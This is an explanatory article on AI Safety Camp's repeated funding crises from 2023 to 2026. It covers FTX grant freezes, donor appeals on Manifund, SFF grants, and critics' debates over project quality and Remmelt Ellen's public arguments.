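# AI Safety Camp's funding crisis and Remmelt Ellen's January 2025 appeal

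## What AI Safety Camp is and how it ran out of money

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online programme for people new to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Participants join a small team and spend about three months on one research or advocacy project, often alongside a degree or a job. The camp began in 2018, and by late 2023 the organisers counted 8 editions, 74 teams and 251 participants. The ninth edition, AISC9, ran in early 2024, and AISC10 followed in early 2025.

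The camp is funded by grants and donations, which ran short after 2022. In January 2024, the two remaining organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, warned that the camp was probably about to end. It survived, but in January 2025 Ellen asked for money again in a post titled "We don't want to post again 'This might be the last AI Safety Camp'".

### How the camp works

Linsefors, a physicist by training, initiated the first camp. Ellen helped launch it and calls himself "at best a co-founder". He had earlier co-founded the Dutch branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the fundraising page for AISC11, Ellen recalls running the third edition across rooms in a Spanish hotel while burned out, then hurriedly switching the fourth to video calls when COVID struck. He ranks those two editions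 as the camp's worst, and both ran on very little money.

The organisers made a bigger change in 2023, when they began building the camp around research leads, who propose the projects. Anyone can apply to be a research lead, whether or not they are known in the field. In the 2022 edition, many projects came from established researchers, who acted as mentors. That may have been an exception. Lucius Bushnaq, who took part that year and went on to work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought it was the only camp with many established mentors.

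Linsefors explained the difference between a mentor and a research lead in the comments under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, 2024), an appeal to donors. A mentor guides other people's development, while a research lead proposes a project, plans it, picks a team and does a good share of the work. She thinks leading a project is much easier than mentoring, so less experienced people can do it, and the hours they put in make up for much of the experience they lack. In return, they get help with a project they care about.

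Prospective leads apply to the camp in September, and in October the organisers comment on their plans and help fix problems in them. Applications to join the teams open in November. The leads interview applicants and choose their teams in December, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April.

Since AISC9 the camp has had two streams, because the organisers disagree about AI risk. Ellen's stream accepts only projects that aim to slow or halt AI development (stop/pause projects), of which AISC9 had four. Linsefors's stream accepts any other project whose lead has a reasonable plan, can explain how the project might reduce the risk, and is unlikely to do much damage.

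The research-lead format made the camp easier to enlarge. Organisers used to spend more time reading team applications than on anything else, and they often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. The research leads can tell, and they now choose the applicants. The supply of senior mentors also no longer limits the camp's size. MATS, a selective research programme often compared with the camp, draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known researchers and has to use their time sparingly. The camp takes open applications, so its pool is much larger. It also has no venues or plane tickets to pay for.

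Linsefors put the cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant, against her guess of about $50,000 for MATS, which is full-time and in person. Her range matches the yearly budgets the organisers were then proposing, $60K to $300K, divided among 100 people, so it reflects planned budgets more than actual spending. The camp grew from 32 team members in AISC4 to 130 in AISC9, which had 26 projects and only two people running it.

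The organisers' attention did not scale. Every project plan needs individual feedback from someone who knows the field, and in the AISC9 round the two organisers had less time for this than they wanted. They rejected a third of the stop/pause proposals and a fifth of the rest, and admitted in their funding case that they had settled for good enough.

### FTX and the freeze

The camp's funding had always been uneven. When a donor asked in January 2025 why others were not keener to fund it, Ellen replied that this often confused the organisers too, and that some years brought very little money and others a sudden large grant. In 2021, one of the good years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which paid for several earlier camps, gave $85K, and SFP, a sister programme of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), gave $35K. SFF itself uses a panel of evaluators to recommend grants, mostly of the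 investor Jaan Tallinn's money. It recommended $130K for the camp in its second round of 2021, but its public list shows nothing more for the camp until 2025.

The camp had also received grants from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's grant-making arm, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022. On 11 November 2022 the exchange filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Some grantees never received money they were counting on, and others tried to return the money they had before they could be ordered to.

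They had reason to worry, because the people who wind up a bankrupt company can sue to recover payments it made before the collapse and use the money to repay its creditors. This is called a clawback, and a charity that has already spent its grant may have to find the money elsewhere. *Habryka's quick takes* reported that EV US, an American charity that housed several effective altruism projects, had asked a court to approve a settlement returning all the FTX money it received in 2022, about $22.5M.

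AI Safety Camp froze $255K against such claims. In June 2023 it also had to freeze a year's salary for its three staff. The two amounts may largely overlap, since three salaries at $7K a month, the rate in the organisers' later budgets, come to $252K a year. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition, AISC9, as volunteers.

The risk of a lawsuit from the FTX estate has mostly passed, at least in the United States. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the deadline for suing grantees was November 2024, and anyone whom the estate had not sued by then, and who had not signed an agreement to extend the period, should be safe. A commenter added that other countries' laws may leave more time, such as six years in New Zealand. This does not show what happened to the camp's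 $255K. Ellen's later accounts of the camp's finances do not mention it, and the AISC11 page counts only about $21K of surplus from past camps.

In late 2023 the camp also still had $99K from the SFF, probably left over from the 2021 grant, but could spend it only on stipends. These small payments, about $1,000 to $1,500 per edition, let participants and research leads take time off other work. People taking part in AISC9 could therefore be sure of some money, even though its organizers could not.

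### Two budgets

In December 2023 the organisers published a funding case for AISC10. Near the start, they wrote that they were out of funding. The camp would go on hold indefinitely unless donors paid for a tenth edition. The version on Manifund, a website where donors pledge money to projects, includes two example budgets.

| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' salaries | 2 people × 4 months × $7K = $56K | 3 people × 6 months × $7K = $126K |
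| Software and similar | $2K | $2K |
| Stipends | none | 40 research leads × $1.5K + 125 team members × $1K = $185K |
| Total | $58K | $313K |

For $58K, the organisers would get the teams started but wouldn't support them during the projects, and they would have no time to evaluate or improve the camp. The normal version costs $255K more, the same sum the camp had frozen. It adds a third organiser and more paid hours, but most of the extra money goes to participants.

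Even in the cheap version, $7K a month comes to only $28K for each organiser, and Linsefors had to think about the other eight months of the year. In the LessWrong discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, she wrote that she could come back and organise another camp if the pay was enough for her to live frugally for the rest of the year. Otherwise she would need a different main income and could promise nothing. She wasn't sure how much would be enough, since that depended partly on what her partner earned. Finding a replacement would also be hard, because the job takes both organising skill and knowledge of AI safety. Most people who have both are busy, and a newcomer would need more hours to do the same work.

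### The January 2024 appeal

A month after the funding case, the camp had raised only €5K, given privately by Bushnaq, and $7K in pledges from five donors on Manifund. Manifund would return the pledges unless the project reached its minimum, which Ellen had set at $28K. On 24 January 2024, with AISC9 already under way, Ellen and Linsefors asked the public for the missing $21K. They wrote that they had no savings left to live on while working unpaid and would have to move on if the money didn't come. That would likely end the camp, they said, because it is hard to restart a programme after its organisers have left. They also quoted an early estimate of what the camp spends per new researcher, from an evaluation they had commissioned.

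The $28K was a low minimum, enough to pay two people for two months, or half of what the budget version allowed for salaries. Ellen seems to have chosen it hoping that more money would come from elsewhere. The organisers thought they could use it to get research leads started over two and a half months, then leave the rest to the leads. Linsefors said that with only $28K, they would attempt something roughly like a camp and she would probably quit afterwards.

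The organisers wrote that most people were surprised to hear the camp had no money, and they guessed that donations would come if more people knew. They were about right, but they had to ask Manifund's staff to extend the deadline by two weeks to keep the fundraiser from being cancelled. According to the transactions listed on Ellen's Manifund profile, the site paid out $48,257 and then another $9,110, from 24 gifts in all. Austin Chen of Manifund praised the organisers for drawing on many members of the community rather than on a single large donation from an established funder. The support did come from many people, but two gifts of $15,000 each made up more than half of the total. Without them, the total would have been about $27.4K, just under the $28K minimum.

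With them it had $57.4K, a few hundred dollars less than the $58K budget version required. On 29 April 2024, just after AISC9 ended, Linsefors announced that AISC10 would run, and she was confident enough to offer bets on it at ten to one. But all the money was for AISC10. Nobody had paid the two organisers for AISC9, the largest camp so far, and there was almost nothing left for stipends.

More trickled in over the rest of the year. By the time of the AISC11 appeal, Ellen reported these sums for the previous twelve months:

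- $65.5K through Manifund, including the $57.4K
- $7.5K from other private donors
- $30K in speculation grants from the SFF, which are small grants that individual evaluators can make early, before the main round. The main round itself gave the camp nothing.

That makes $103K, nearly twice the smaller budget and about a third of the normal one.

However, it does not cover what AISC10 cost. In his final report, Ellen put the spending at $189K: $110K in salaries for three organisers, $76K in stipends for research leads and people in low-income countries, and $3K for software and team expenses. In an update from about July 2024, he wrote that the organisers had just "found funds" for both the AISC9 backpay and the AISC10 salaries, with some left over for stipends and for trying out an extra organiser, but he did not name the source. The sums he listed as raised that year fall at least $86K short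 of AISC10's costs, before any backpay, so the camp may have been drawing on money it already held. The frozen FTX grants are an obvious candidate, but the timing would be odd because the deadline for clawback suits was still four months off, and nothing Ellen has written confirms it.

The volunteers got their pay about a year after they had agreed to work without it, and AISC10 was much better funded than the budget version. But on 4 December 2024 the organisers added a line to the top of their old appeal, "This might be the last AI Safety Camp", saying they still needed money for the next month's stipends and for salaries to run the eleventh edition.

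## The January 2025 appeal and what came of it

On 21 January 2025 Ellen, who posts under his first name, published *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (Remmelt, 2025), which is just a link to the AISC11 fundraising page on Manifund. The organisers had already shared that page on 23 December, under the title "Funding Case: AI Safety Camp 11". In late January the fundraiser had only about $6K in pledges, and donors would get their money back unless it reached $15K by 1 February.

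The new title drew more discussion, though not necessarily in the camp's favour. On LessWrong, the December post has 60 points and 4 comments, while the January one has 36 points and 17 comments. Both appear on the profile of Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher with a background in cognitive science, who was taking over the technical projects from Linsefors as she stepped back to become an adviser. In the comments on the fundraising page, she said she was tired of organising, as she tends to be after running the same event a couple of times, but still thought the camp was great.

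### What each tier would pay for

Ellen set out what he and Kralisch would do at four levels of funding.

| Amount raised | Projects | What the money would add |
|---|---|---|
| $15K | 10 | Two organisers at $18K each, but no official edition |
| $40K | 25 | Two organisers at $30.5K each, to run AISC11 |
| $70K | 35 | A third organiser |
| $300K | 40 | Stipends |

The salaries add up only if they include the roughly $21K left over from past camps. Adding that to $15K gives $36K, or $18K per organiser. Adding it to $40K gives $61K, or $30.5K each, slightly more than the $28K in the previous year's budget version. Going from $40K to $70K would cover about one more salary at the same rate.

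Ellen called the $18K a basic income that would save the two organisers from having to find new jobs in 2025. They might each support projects in their own field, or hold an informal event for past participants. They would go back to full editions once grantmakers had more money.

A full edition looks like the best value of the four, since going from $15K to $40K adds 15 projects at about $1.7K each. The third organiser adds ten more at $3K each. The last $230K adds only five, because almost all of it goes to participants. It would cover stipends of $1.5K each for 40 research leads and $1K each for 150 team members, plus a 9% administration fee. That is the most stipends would require, since the camp offers them only to people who say the money would help their work.

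John Salter asked about this imbalance in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Remmelt's post. He wrote that it was tempting to think stipends made up more than 80% of the cost and brought less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that they made up 76% of the cost and agreed that they probably didn't provide much more than 20% of the value. She called them the least cost-effective part of the camp, which was why they came last in the budget.

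If she was right, the other 24% of the money produces nearly 80% of the value, and a dollar spent on running the camp produces at least ten times as much value as a dollar spent on stipends. Her value figure was a guess, but it would have to be badly off for stipends to be the better use of money. She thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably cost-effective, but she would rather save the rest of the stipend money as runway for future camps.

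Ellen was more positive about stipends. He wrote that they help people commit to a project and spare young researchers from taking side jobs, which also reduces the organisers' work. Chris Leong, who led a project in AISC10, said his stipend had let him worry less about money and concentrate on the work. Still, a donor who accepted Linsefors's estimate had little reason to fund more than the first $70K. The $300K goal at the top of the page made the camp seem much more expensive than it was.

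Salter also asked what the participants would have been doing without the camp. Linsefors's reply didn't take that up.

### The incubator and the talent funnel

The organisers gave donors two reasons to pay, and thought that either might be enough.

One argument for donating was that the camp is an incubator, where people can start work in neglected directions and carry on together afterwards. AISC11 would have room for new approaches to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), research on whether humans could control a far more capable system, neglected legal regulation, and campaigns to slow AI down. A donor who doesn't know which approach to alignment will work can spread a small gift over dozens of attempts. Someone who thinks nobody will solve alignment in time might give to support the campaigns.

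Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab grew out of a camp project, said that volunteers at the camp can start on ideas that wouldn't yet meet a funder's bar. Some of these projects fail, Gil said, but those with early results can raise money more easily.

The drawback is that an ordinary donation pays for projects with opposite assumptions. Ellen himself told Austin Chen of Manifund that he worries about those that treat large AI systems as easy to make safe, because companies could use their results to make dangerous systems look safe. Linsefors also wants AI development to slow down, but thinks technical alignment is worth attempting at the same time.

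The other reason was that the camp brings newcomers into the field by giving them a concrete project to work on. The organisers conceded that many programmes now did this, and that the field was shorter of salaries and of people to manage organisations than of newcomers. They asked only for enough to keep the camp going. They argued that institutions were becoming aware of AI risk and might soon pay for many more jobs, and that the camp could then supply people with a security mindset, the habit of looking first for ways a system could fail. If the organisers had moved on by then, someone would have to rebuild the camp from scratch, which they said would cost more than keeping it running.

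That comparison isn't enough to settle the matter. The field might never want the camp back, in which case nobody would have to pay to restart it. The wait might also last several years, and the camp would be producing something in the meantime. Suppose that keeping it going costs K a year, that a year's projects are worth V to the donor, that restarting would cost R, and that there is a chance p that the field will want the camp again after n years. Then keeping it going is the better choice if

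n × (K − V) < p × R

Based on the tiers, K is $36K for the ten-project version and $61K for a full edition. New donors could pay less in 2025, but only because the camp had a $21K surplus, which it could spend only once. If a donor puts no value on the projects and sees an even chance that the field will want the camp back in a year, restarting would have to cost more than $72K to justify funding the small version, or more than $122K to justify the full one. A three-year wait triples both thresholds.

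The organisers didn't estimate R, the cost of restarting the camp. As a rough guess, if two new people needed a year to rebuild it at $7K a month each, R would be $168K. At even odds, that would justify paying for about two years of the small version or one full edition. So the argument works for a short wait but weakens quickly as the wait gets longer.

The restart argument is also relevant only to a donor who thinks the camp is worth something, but less than its budget. For anyone else, the decision depends on how good the camp is. If a year's projects are worth at least what they cost, the left side is zero or negative, and the camp deserves the money whatever a restart would cost.

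Other programmes lower p because they could expand instead. Demand for the camp was growing, with AISC10 drawing 405 applications, up 65% on the year before, while the number of projects rose only 19%, to 32. But applications reflect what newcomers want, and the argument depends on what employers and funders will want later. Donors also can't entirely prevent the need to replace organisers. Linsefors left because she was tired, and probably would have left even with a better salary. Her departure was less disruptive because Ellen was still there and Kralisch already knew the work.

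### Steady money

Chen, who gave $1,000 himself, had asked why other donors weren't keener. After years of uneven income, Ellen wanted stability. If the organisers knew they would have money for the next few editions, they could commit fully and plan ahead instead of "organising on the fly". He admitted this wasn't a sexy thing to ask for.

Ellen's main evidence was the very small budgets of AISC3 and AISC4. Those editions alone don't show much about the effect of money, since burnout and COVID also did damage. The timing of the grants is more telling, because the LTFF and SFP grants of 2021 came right after what he thinks was the camp's worst stretch, and the camp lost funding later, when he thought it was better. Those funders don't seem to have been responding to quality as he saw it.

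But some participants in the weak editions got a lot out of them. JJ Hepburn said that AISC3 had probably brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months, and Leong said the 2020 edition had been immensely valuable to him. Lucius Bushnaq thought the camp had kept getting very good results on very little money. These are supporters writing on a fundraising page, so their praise is to be expected. But if they are right, the low budgets harmed the organisers more than the participants. A donor could easily conclude that the camp doesn't need more money, and keep thinking so until the organisers quit.

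### Two gifts and an eleventh edition

The fundraiser reached its minimum, but only with the help of two large gifts. The transactions on Ellen's Manifund profile show 17 gifts adding up to $7,980, then one of $12,020, which brought the total to exactly $20,000, and one of $20,000, which brought it to exactly $40,000, the price of a full edition. Someone seems to have been filling the gap on purpose. Without those two gifts, the fundraiser would have been about $7K short, and the organisers would have got nothing.

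Smaller donations and one late gift of $5,000 brought the total to $45,115. That was enough for AISC11 but left no money for a third organiser, let alone stipends for everyone.

The 11th edition ran from January to April 2026. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects, two more than the organisers had promised for $40K and five fewer than in AISC10. The camp asked team members for ten hours a week. One team planned short videos about the risk of losing control of AI. Another set out to simulate a market in permits for large training runs, in which some companies cheat and inspectors miss things. The organisers wrote that every project had a plausible way of doing good "under some reasonable assumptions", and that those assumptions differed between projects.

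Ellen had counted about five stop/pause projects in each of the two previous editions, roughly a sixth of the total. Before AISC11 began, AI Safety Camp reported on a donation page that the number had doubled to ten, about a third of the camp. Kralisch had "just managed" to evaluate 31 proposals in his stream, and accepted 19. In AISC9 the organisers had rejected only a fifth of the proposals outside the stop/pause stream, so Kralisch was either stricter or had weaker proposals to choose from.

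### One track out of three

In 2025, the organisers also got the large grant they had hoped for. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators worked that year in a Main Track of six people and Fairness and Freedom Tracks of three each. The Freedom Track recommended $200K for AI Safety Camp, and the other two tracks recommended nothing.

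The SFF also calculates what an average of all twelve evaluators would fund, and the camp, like most grantees, got nothing from that either. The SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not. That suits the camp, whose projects are so varied that few people will like all of them. MATS received $289K in the same round, entirely from the Main Track.

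The SFF named two of the three Freedom Track evaluators, and both had publicly supported the camp. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, had called it the "gold standard" for this type of programme, and the organisers put his words at the top of their appeal. Nell Watson had brought projects to several editions and gave $200 to the AISC11 fundraiser. The SFF did not break its figures down by evaluator, so the $200K may have come from either of them, the anonymous third evaluator, or some combination. It is much better evidence that a few people were enthusiastic about the camp than that funders had changed their minds.

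The grant was a good result for the restart argument. The organisers had said they could hold out until grantmakers had more to give, and the wait lasted less than a year. The SFF had expected to recommend $10–20M in that round and recommended $34.3M. The incubator argument also got some support, because AI Standards Lab, together with Holtman Systems Research, received $328K, more than the camp did.

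But more than half of the camp's $200K was conditional. The SFF pledged to match, dollar for dollar, up to $110K that the camp raised from other donors by 31 March 2026. Of the rest, the camp had already received $20K as a speculation grant, and $70K had no matching condition. Applicants could choose whether to take part of their funding as a matching pledge, and those who did got a boost in the evaluation. The pledge may have helped the camp get a larger recommendation, but the organisers, who were tired of asking the public for money, had to fundraise again to receive the full amount.

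### The twelfth edition

AI Safety Camp first sought the matching money through the donation site Every.org. The camp told donors that the SFF would otherwise keep the money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. The matched funds would go to AISC11, for low-income stipends, team expenses and a $10K salary raise. Donors could now earmark gifts of $5K or more for a particular kind of work. Ellen had been reluctant to allow this, partly because he thought it could cause conflict within the camp. Two donors gave a total of $15K for stop/pause projects, and a third gave $5K with no restriction.

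That left $90K of the pledge. Ellen tried to raise exactly that amount on Manifund in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, with a minimum of $20K and a closing date of 6 March 2026. With 41 days to go, he had no offers.

The fundraiser on Manifund has two tiers. The first, up to $126K, covers the organisers' salaries and support for the projects, including up to $1K per project for tools and computing. The second, up to $180K, would give the camp some runway, and the organisers would look for another colleague. Neither tier lists stipends. The figures seem to include the match, since $90K in donations plus $90K from the SFF would make $180K. The organisers also planned to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously and to start more projects in areas they considered neglected, especially slowing down AI.

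Once again, most of the money came from one donor. Ellen's transactions show a gift of $40,000, followed by four small ones that took the total to $40,290. With the match, that would come to about $80.6K, less than two thirds of the basic budget. When the organisers advertised the fundraiser on LessWrong on 9 March, they had three weeks left to claim the remaining $50K of the pledge. The post got no comments. Only small gifts reached the Manifund page after the $40,000, so most of the $50K probably lapsed, unless the camp found donors elsewhere.

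It is unclear whether AISC12 will run in 2027. The organisers may be able to cover the gap with other money, such as what remains of the SFF grant. In late November 2026, Ellen's profile still listed him as coordinating the camp with Kralisch and showed about $13K in his account, but he had posted no update there about a new edition. By early September in each of the two previous years, the organisers had invited people to lead projects, and by early November they had published the list of projects.

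## Why funders and critics held back, and the replies

The camp kept depending on one or two large gifts because most of the funds that specialise in AI safety had stopped paying for it. Few explained why in public. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, gave the most detailed explanation. He assessed the camp for the LTFF.

### Project quality

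Habryka described his assessment in January 2024, in the comments under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He had judged an upcoming edition, which he thought was the online one in 2023, mainly by its research leads and their teams. He gave the leads more weight than he would have before because the camp was moving to the research-lead format. Almost none of the leads or their research directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, and he recommended against a grant. He still thought the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp had been good, but the new leads seemed so much weaker that he didn't trust the old results as a guide to camps after 2021.

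It makes sense to discount a programme's record when the programme has changed, but Habryka was predicting results from plans, before the teams had done any work. One project from the 2023 edition, on policy for high-risk AI, later raised $594K from four funders, according to the AISC11 fundraising page. It may have been one of the few he liked, so it doesn't prove him wrong. But if most of an edition's value comes from one or two such projects, a weak average matters less than it seems.

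In their December 2023 funding case, the organisers wrote that the same person had evaluated them for both the LTFF and the SFF in the previous round. An organiser's reply to Habryka on LessWrong makes clear that he was this evaluator. The organisers wrote that he was too busy this time, but guessed that he wouldn't be very interested in most of the projects or in the stop/pause work.

Linda Linsefors replied to him in the comments on AI Safety Camp's AISC11 page. She didn't want to dismiss his view, but she said it was one person's opinion and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of what others in the field do. She suggested that the new format might have made him look more closely at individual projects, or that it might produce fewer projects he likes. She also pointed out that he stopped supporting the camp just as AI safety funding became scarce, when funders would probably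 have been raising their standards anyway.

The camp is deliberately open to many directions, and projects that meet its minimum standard don't compete for places. Linsefors thinks the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people are more likely to find it if they follow their own ideas. She isn't surprised when someone finds most of the listed projects weak, but she expects readers to disagree about which ones are good.

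The organisers could test that by asking several evaluators to rank the same list separately. If the evaluators pick different favourites, the camp has to accept the weak-looking projects to keep its variety. If they all pick the same five, the camp could drop many of the others and lose little. In the SFF's 2025 round, one of three tracks of evaluators recommended money for the camp, which suggests that tastes differ, but those evaluators were judging the whole camp, not individual projects.

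Bushnaq looked briefly at the AISC9 projects in January 2024 and thought they were no worse on average than the 2022 projects. This surprised him, because established mentors had proposed the earlier ones.

Weak projects can also waste participants' time. Linsefors said one person from the 2023 edition regretted joining, because they could have learned more elsewhere. She took this seriously, but she thinks most people would learn more from a mediocre project than on their own. Many more people want to work on AI safety than there are places. Chris Leong, who was grateful to the camp, still wanted it to filter projects more. He thought newcomers would learn to judge research better if every project needed a strong account of how it could help. Linsefors replied that the organisers already required an account that made sense.

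### Ellen's public arguments

Remmelt Ellen believes that nobody could keep a fully autonomous AI system safe in the long run. A more capable system needs more components, and the number of ways they can affect each other and the world grows faster than the number of components. Some of those effects would help the machinery survive and spread, much as in evolution. He thinks no control system, even a superintelligent one, could detect and correct all the dangerous effects.

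The first step is easy to accept, since ten components can interact in 45 pairs and twenty in 190, but it doesn't follow that control must fail. Engineers keep computer memory reliable without modelling every interaction between billions of transistors, because they only have to catch the errors that matter. Ellen would need to show that harmful effects grow faster than they can be corrected, which is much harder than showing that the total number of effects does. He was leading a project with the researcher Anders Sandberg to put the argument into mathematics, and at least some funders thought the question was worth studying. By January 2025 this work had received $305K in grants, all from the SFF, which is more than the SFF recommended for the camp itself that year.

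In January 2024, the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa asked why Ellen kept sharing the writing of Forrest Landry, an engineer whose arguments Ellen was trying to explain to the field. Kwa was 90% sure that Landry's work was crankery. He said he wasn't attacking Ellen's character, but he worried that Ellen couldn't tell such work from good research, which is a serious concern about someone who selects projects.

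Ellen admitted that he had caused friction by sharing posts that weren't polished enough, but he thought people were judging a difficult argument by first impressions. He argued that even if Kwa were 95% sure it was wrong, the other 5% mattered, because the field should know if alignment is impossible. That is a fair reason for somebody to check the argument, but it applies to any claim with high enough stakes, and nobody has time to check them all. Kwa also thought that if alignment is impossible, it is probably for a completely different reason.

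A year later, in the LessWrong discussion of the new appeal, Habryka wrote that Ellen's public conduct was his main reason for not supporting the camp. He said Ellen made arguments that didn't make sense, stated wrong things with great confidence, and reacted badly when people tried to explain the problems. Otherwise, he would have considered filling the funding gap himself. He called the aim of stopping AI "pretty reasonable and good", but his best guess was that it would be slightly good if the camp shut down, and he hoped someone else would take up similar work.

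In the same discussion, a former participant raised almost the opposite objection. They valued technical safety research but thought Ellen's campaigns against AI art and for stopping AI probably made the camp harmful overall. The organisers could hardly satisfy both critics. Moving the advocacy elsewhere might have won back the participant, but Habryka objected to Ellen's reasoning.

Ellen asked Habryka to be specific, and complained that people on the forum dismissed anyone with unpopular ideas before properly discussing their ideas. Habryka answered that people had already spent many hours giving him feedback. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, had argued with Ellen about the theory during the 2022 camp. As Ellen remembers it, Bushnaq thought a superintelligence would be powerful enough to control whatever evolution might select for. Bushnaq stopped because the discussion was draining and he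 didn't think he was getting through. He still liked and respected Ellen, and said Ellen had argued in good faith, but he thought Ellen was wrong in a way that people associate with cranks.

He nevertheless gave to the camp again. Bushnaq pointed out that Ellen had been posting the same sort of thing in 2022, and that year's edition was fantastic. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Ellen's theories must spoil the camp. But Habryka thought the camp had changed since then. He considered the record of the last few editions negative, though not with great confidence, and said many people close to the camp had told him it had got worse. Bushnaq hadn't heard this from anyone. It gave him "serious pause", and he asked Habryka to share some of what he had been told.

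Linsefors doubted that Ellen's views could have affected project quality. Each organiser can accept projects without the others' agreement, and so far Ellen hadn't accepted any that Linsefors would have rejected. Once projects are accepted, the research leads run them with very little involvement from the organisers, so Ellen has little influence over the technical projects, which make up most of the camp. Her reply doesn't answer Habryka's other concern, about who gets to shape the culture of a community.

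Replacing Ellen would have been risky. Linsefors estimated that without someone committed to the camp for the long term, it would have about a 50% chance of dying out each year. Ellen had been that person from the start. Although some funders objected to him, he also did nearly all the fundraising, because Linsefors had found grant applications too painful since 2021, when the LTFF agreed to pay a colleague's salary but not hers.

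Habryka thought Ellen was driving away participants as well as donors. He had heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated over the camp because of Ellen, and he expected almost any well-informed person he knew to count Ellen among their top three considerations. Linsefors said she would be surprised if the effect was significant.

The number of applications supports her. By the organisers' count in late 2023, it had stayed between about 220 and 230 a year for three years. It later jumped to 405 for AISC10. The camp had no shortage of applicants, whatever effect Ellen's reputation had. But the total doesn't show who stayed away. Habryka was talking about people who already know the field, and a few dozen experienced researchers could avoid the camp without noticeably changing the total. Interest in AI safety was also growing, so applications might have risen even more without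 Ellen. Figures on applicants' experience, or a survey of people who considered applying and didn't, would be more useful.

### Mixed projects, stipends and a low bar

In *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)* (2025), Gergő Gáspár, who founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary, called the camp's track record excellent but thought its main problem was how it presented and organised itself. He had taken part in the camp but had no experience of making grants, and he was trying to imagine what donors would worry about.

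He thought many donors would want to fund technical research but not advocacy, or the other way round. He compared the camp to a charity that provides both mosquito nets and cataract surgery, where a donor might reasonably want to choose between the two. Some potential research leads, such as government employees, might also find it risky to work with an organisation that hosts campaigns to pause AI.

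Ellen told him that the organisers didn't want people to split into factions, each raising money for its own side. Ellen said he would be uncomfortable if one organiser were paid less than another because their projects were less popular. He added that separate salaries wouldn't make much sense anyway, since each organiser spends at least half their time on communications and operations for the whole camp.

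Gáspár's groups in Hungary share an operations team and still raise money from different funders, so the arrangement can work. But if a donor pays for technical projects and the camp then moves its unrestricted money to advocacy, the donor has still supported advocacy. Only separate accounts or a full split would prevent that, and Linsefors didn't expect "pretending to be two different programs" to help much. The organisers had already offered in their 2023 funding case to earmark money for anything a donor wanted, two years before they began advertising the option.

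Gáspár mostly agreed with Linsefors about stipends. He pointed to SPAR, another part-time research programme, which runs without them, and thought the camp should have kept the money as runway. For AISC10 the camp offered $1,000 each to 42 people in low-income countries who had asked for it, and turned down 81 other requests. Ellen thought this reached people who could use the money. Gáspár was less sure, since a student in Cambridge who struggles to buy groceries might need it more than one with well-off parents in a poorer country. But the organisers didn't have time to check each case.

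Gáspár also thought the bar for research leads was probably too low. He argued that the weakest projects made the camp less prestigious, which might discourage strong researchers from leading projects there. He hadn't studied the projects himself, and relied on knowledgeable people who had raised the issue. He suggested that applicants whose projects weren't good enough could lead study groups on an existing curriculum instead.

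Linsefors replied that the camp was trying to start worthwhile projects that otherwise wouldn't happen, not to attract high-profile leads, who can find collaborators through MATS, SPAR or a post on LessWrong. One example is the project Tristan Williams led in AISC9. He thought he probably lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR, but the camp judged him largely on his idea. A higher bar for leads might have made the camp look better to funders, but it might also have kept him out. Two members of his team later turned to AI safety work, and at least one told him that the project was a significant part of that decision.

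Leong agreed that the camp shouldn't compete on prestige, but warned that the organisers couldn't keep announcing that each camp might be the last, and that donors would want a plan for making the camp financially viable. Linsefors wanted more evidence that the suggested changes would bring in money before she restructured anything. She said the camp had survived every year by running the programme its organisers thought best. That is true, but in AISC9 it survived because two people worked without knowing whether anyone would pay them.

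### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety work. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why it didn't support the camp, Ellen gave several reasons. He said its grant programmes didn't fit because they were for people making early career decisions, university courses, or programmes that select people they consider highly talented. The camp had therefore not made a normal application. It had only sent a short one in early 2023, asking for money to replace its FTX grants, which Open Philanthropy rejected.

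He had also heard that another organisation had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to get its funding, which he and Linsefors weren't prepared to do. He had criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting companies that were trying to build human-level AI. He stood by the criticism but admitted that he had been "quite in your face" about it, and thought it might have counted against the camp.

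Gáspár suspected that Ellen's public positions were the obstacle. He wrote that it would be political suicide for Open Philanthropy to fund the camp, even if its staff wanted to. Eli Rose, who led the team responsible for this kind of grant and had evaluated the camp, replied in the comments that the organisers' part in protests by the group Stop AI had played no role in the decision. Rose thought it quite unlikely that protest activity alone would be a significant factor for any such programme. Gáspár added a note to his post pointing readers to Rose's correction.

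Rose ruled out the protests but didn't give the actual reason. The evaluators may have disliked the projects, the format or Ellen's other public arguments. Open Philanthropy did support work that came out of the camp, giving $200K to the 2023 project on high-risk AI. That would be consistent with a funder that prefers to wait and fund the successes, which costs it less but requires someone else to pay for the camp.

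Linsefors still thought that Ellen's image was making it harder to raise money, and suggested that worried donors give anonymously, as some had done before. Anonymity might help individuals who are worried about their reputations, but it wouldn't help people who think Ellen's judgement is poor or foundations that publish their grants.

### Scarce money and other people's refusals

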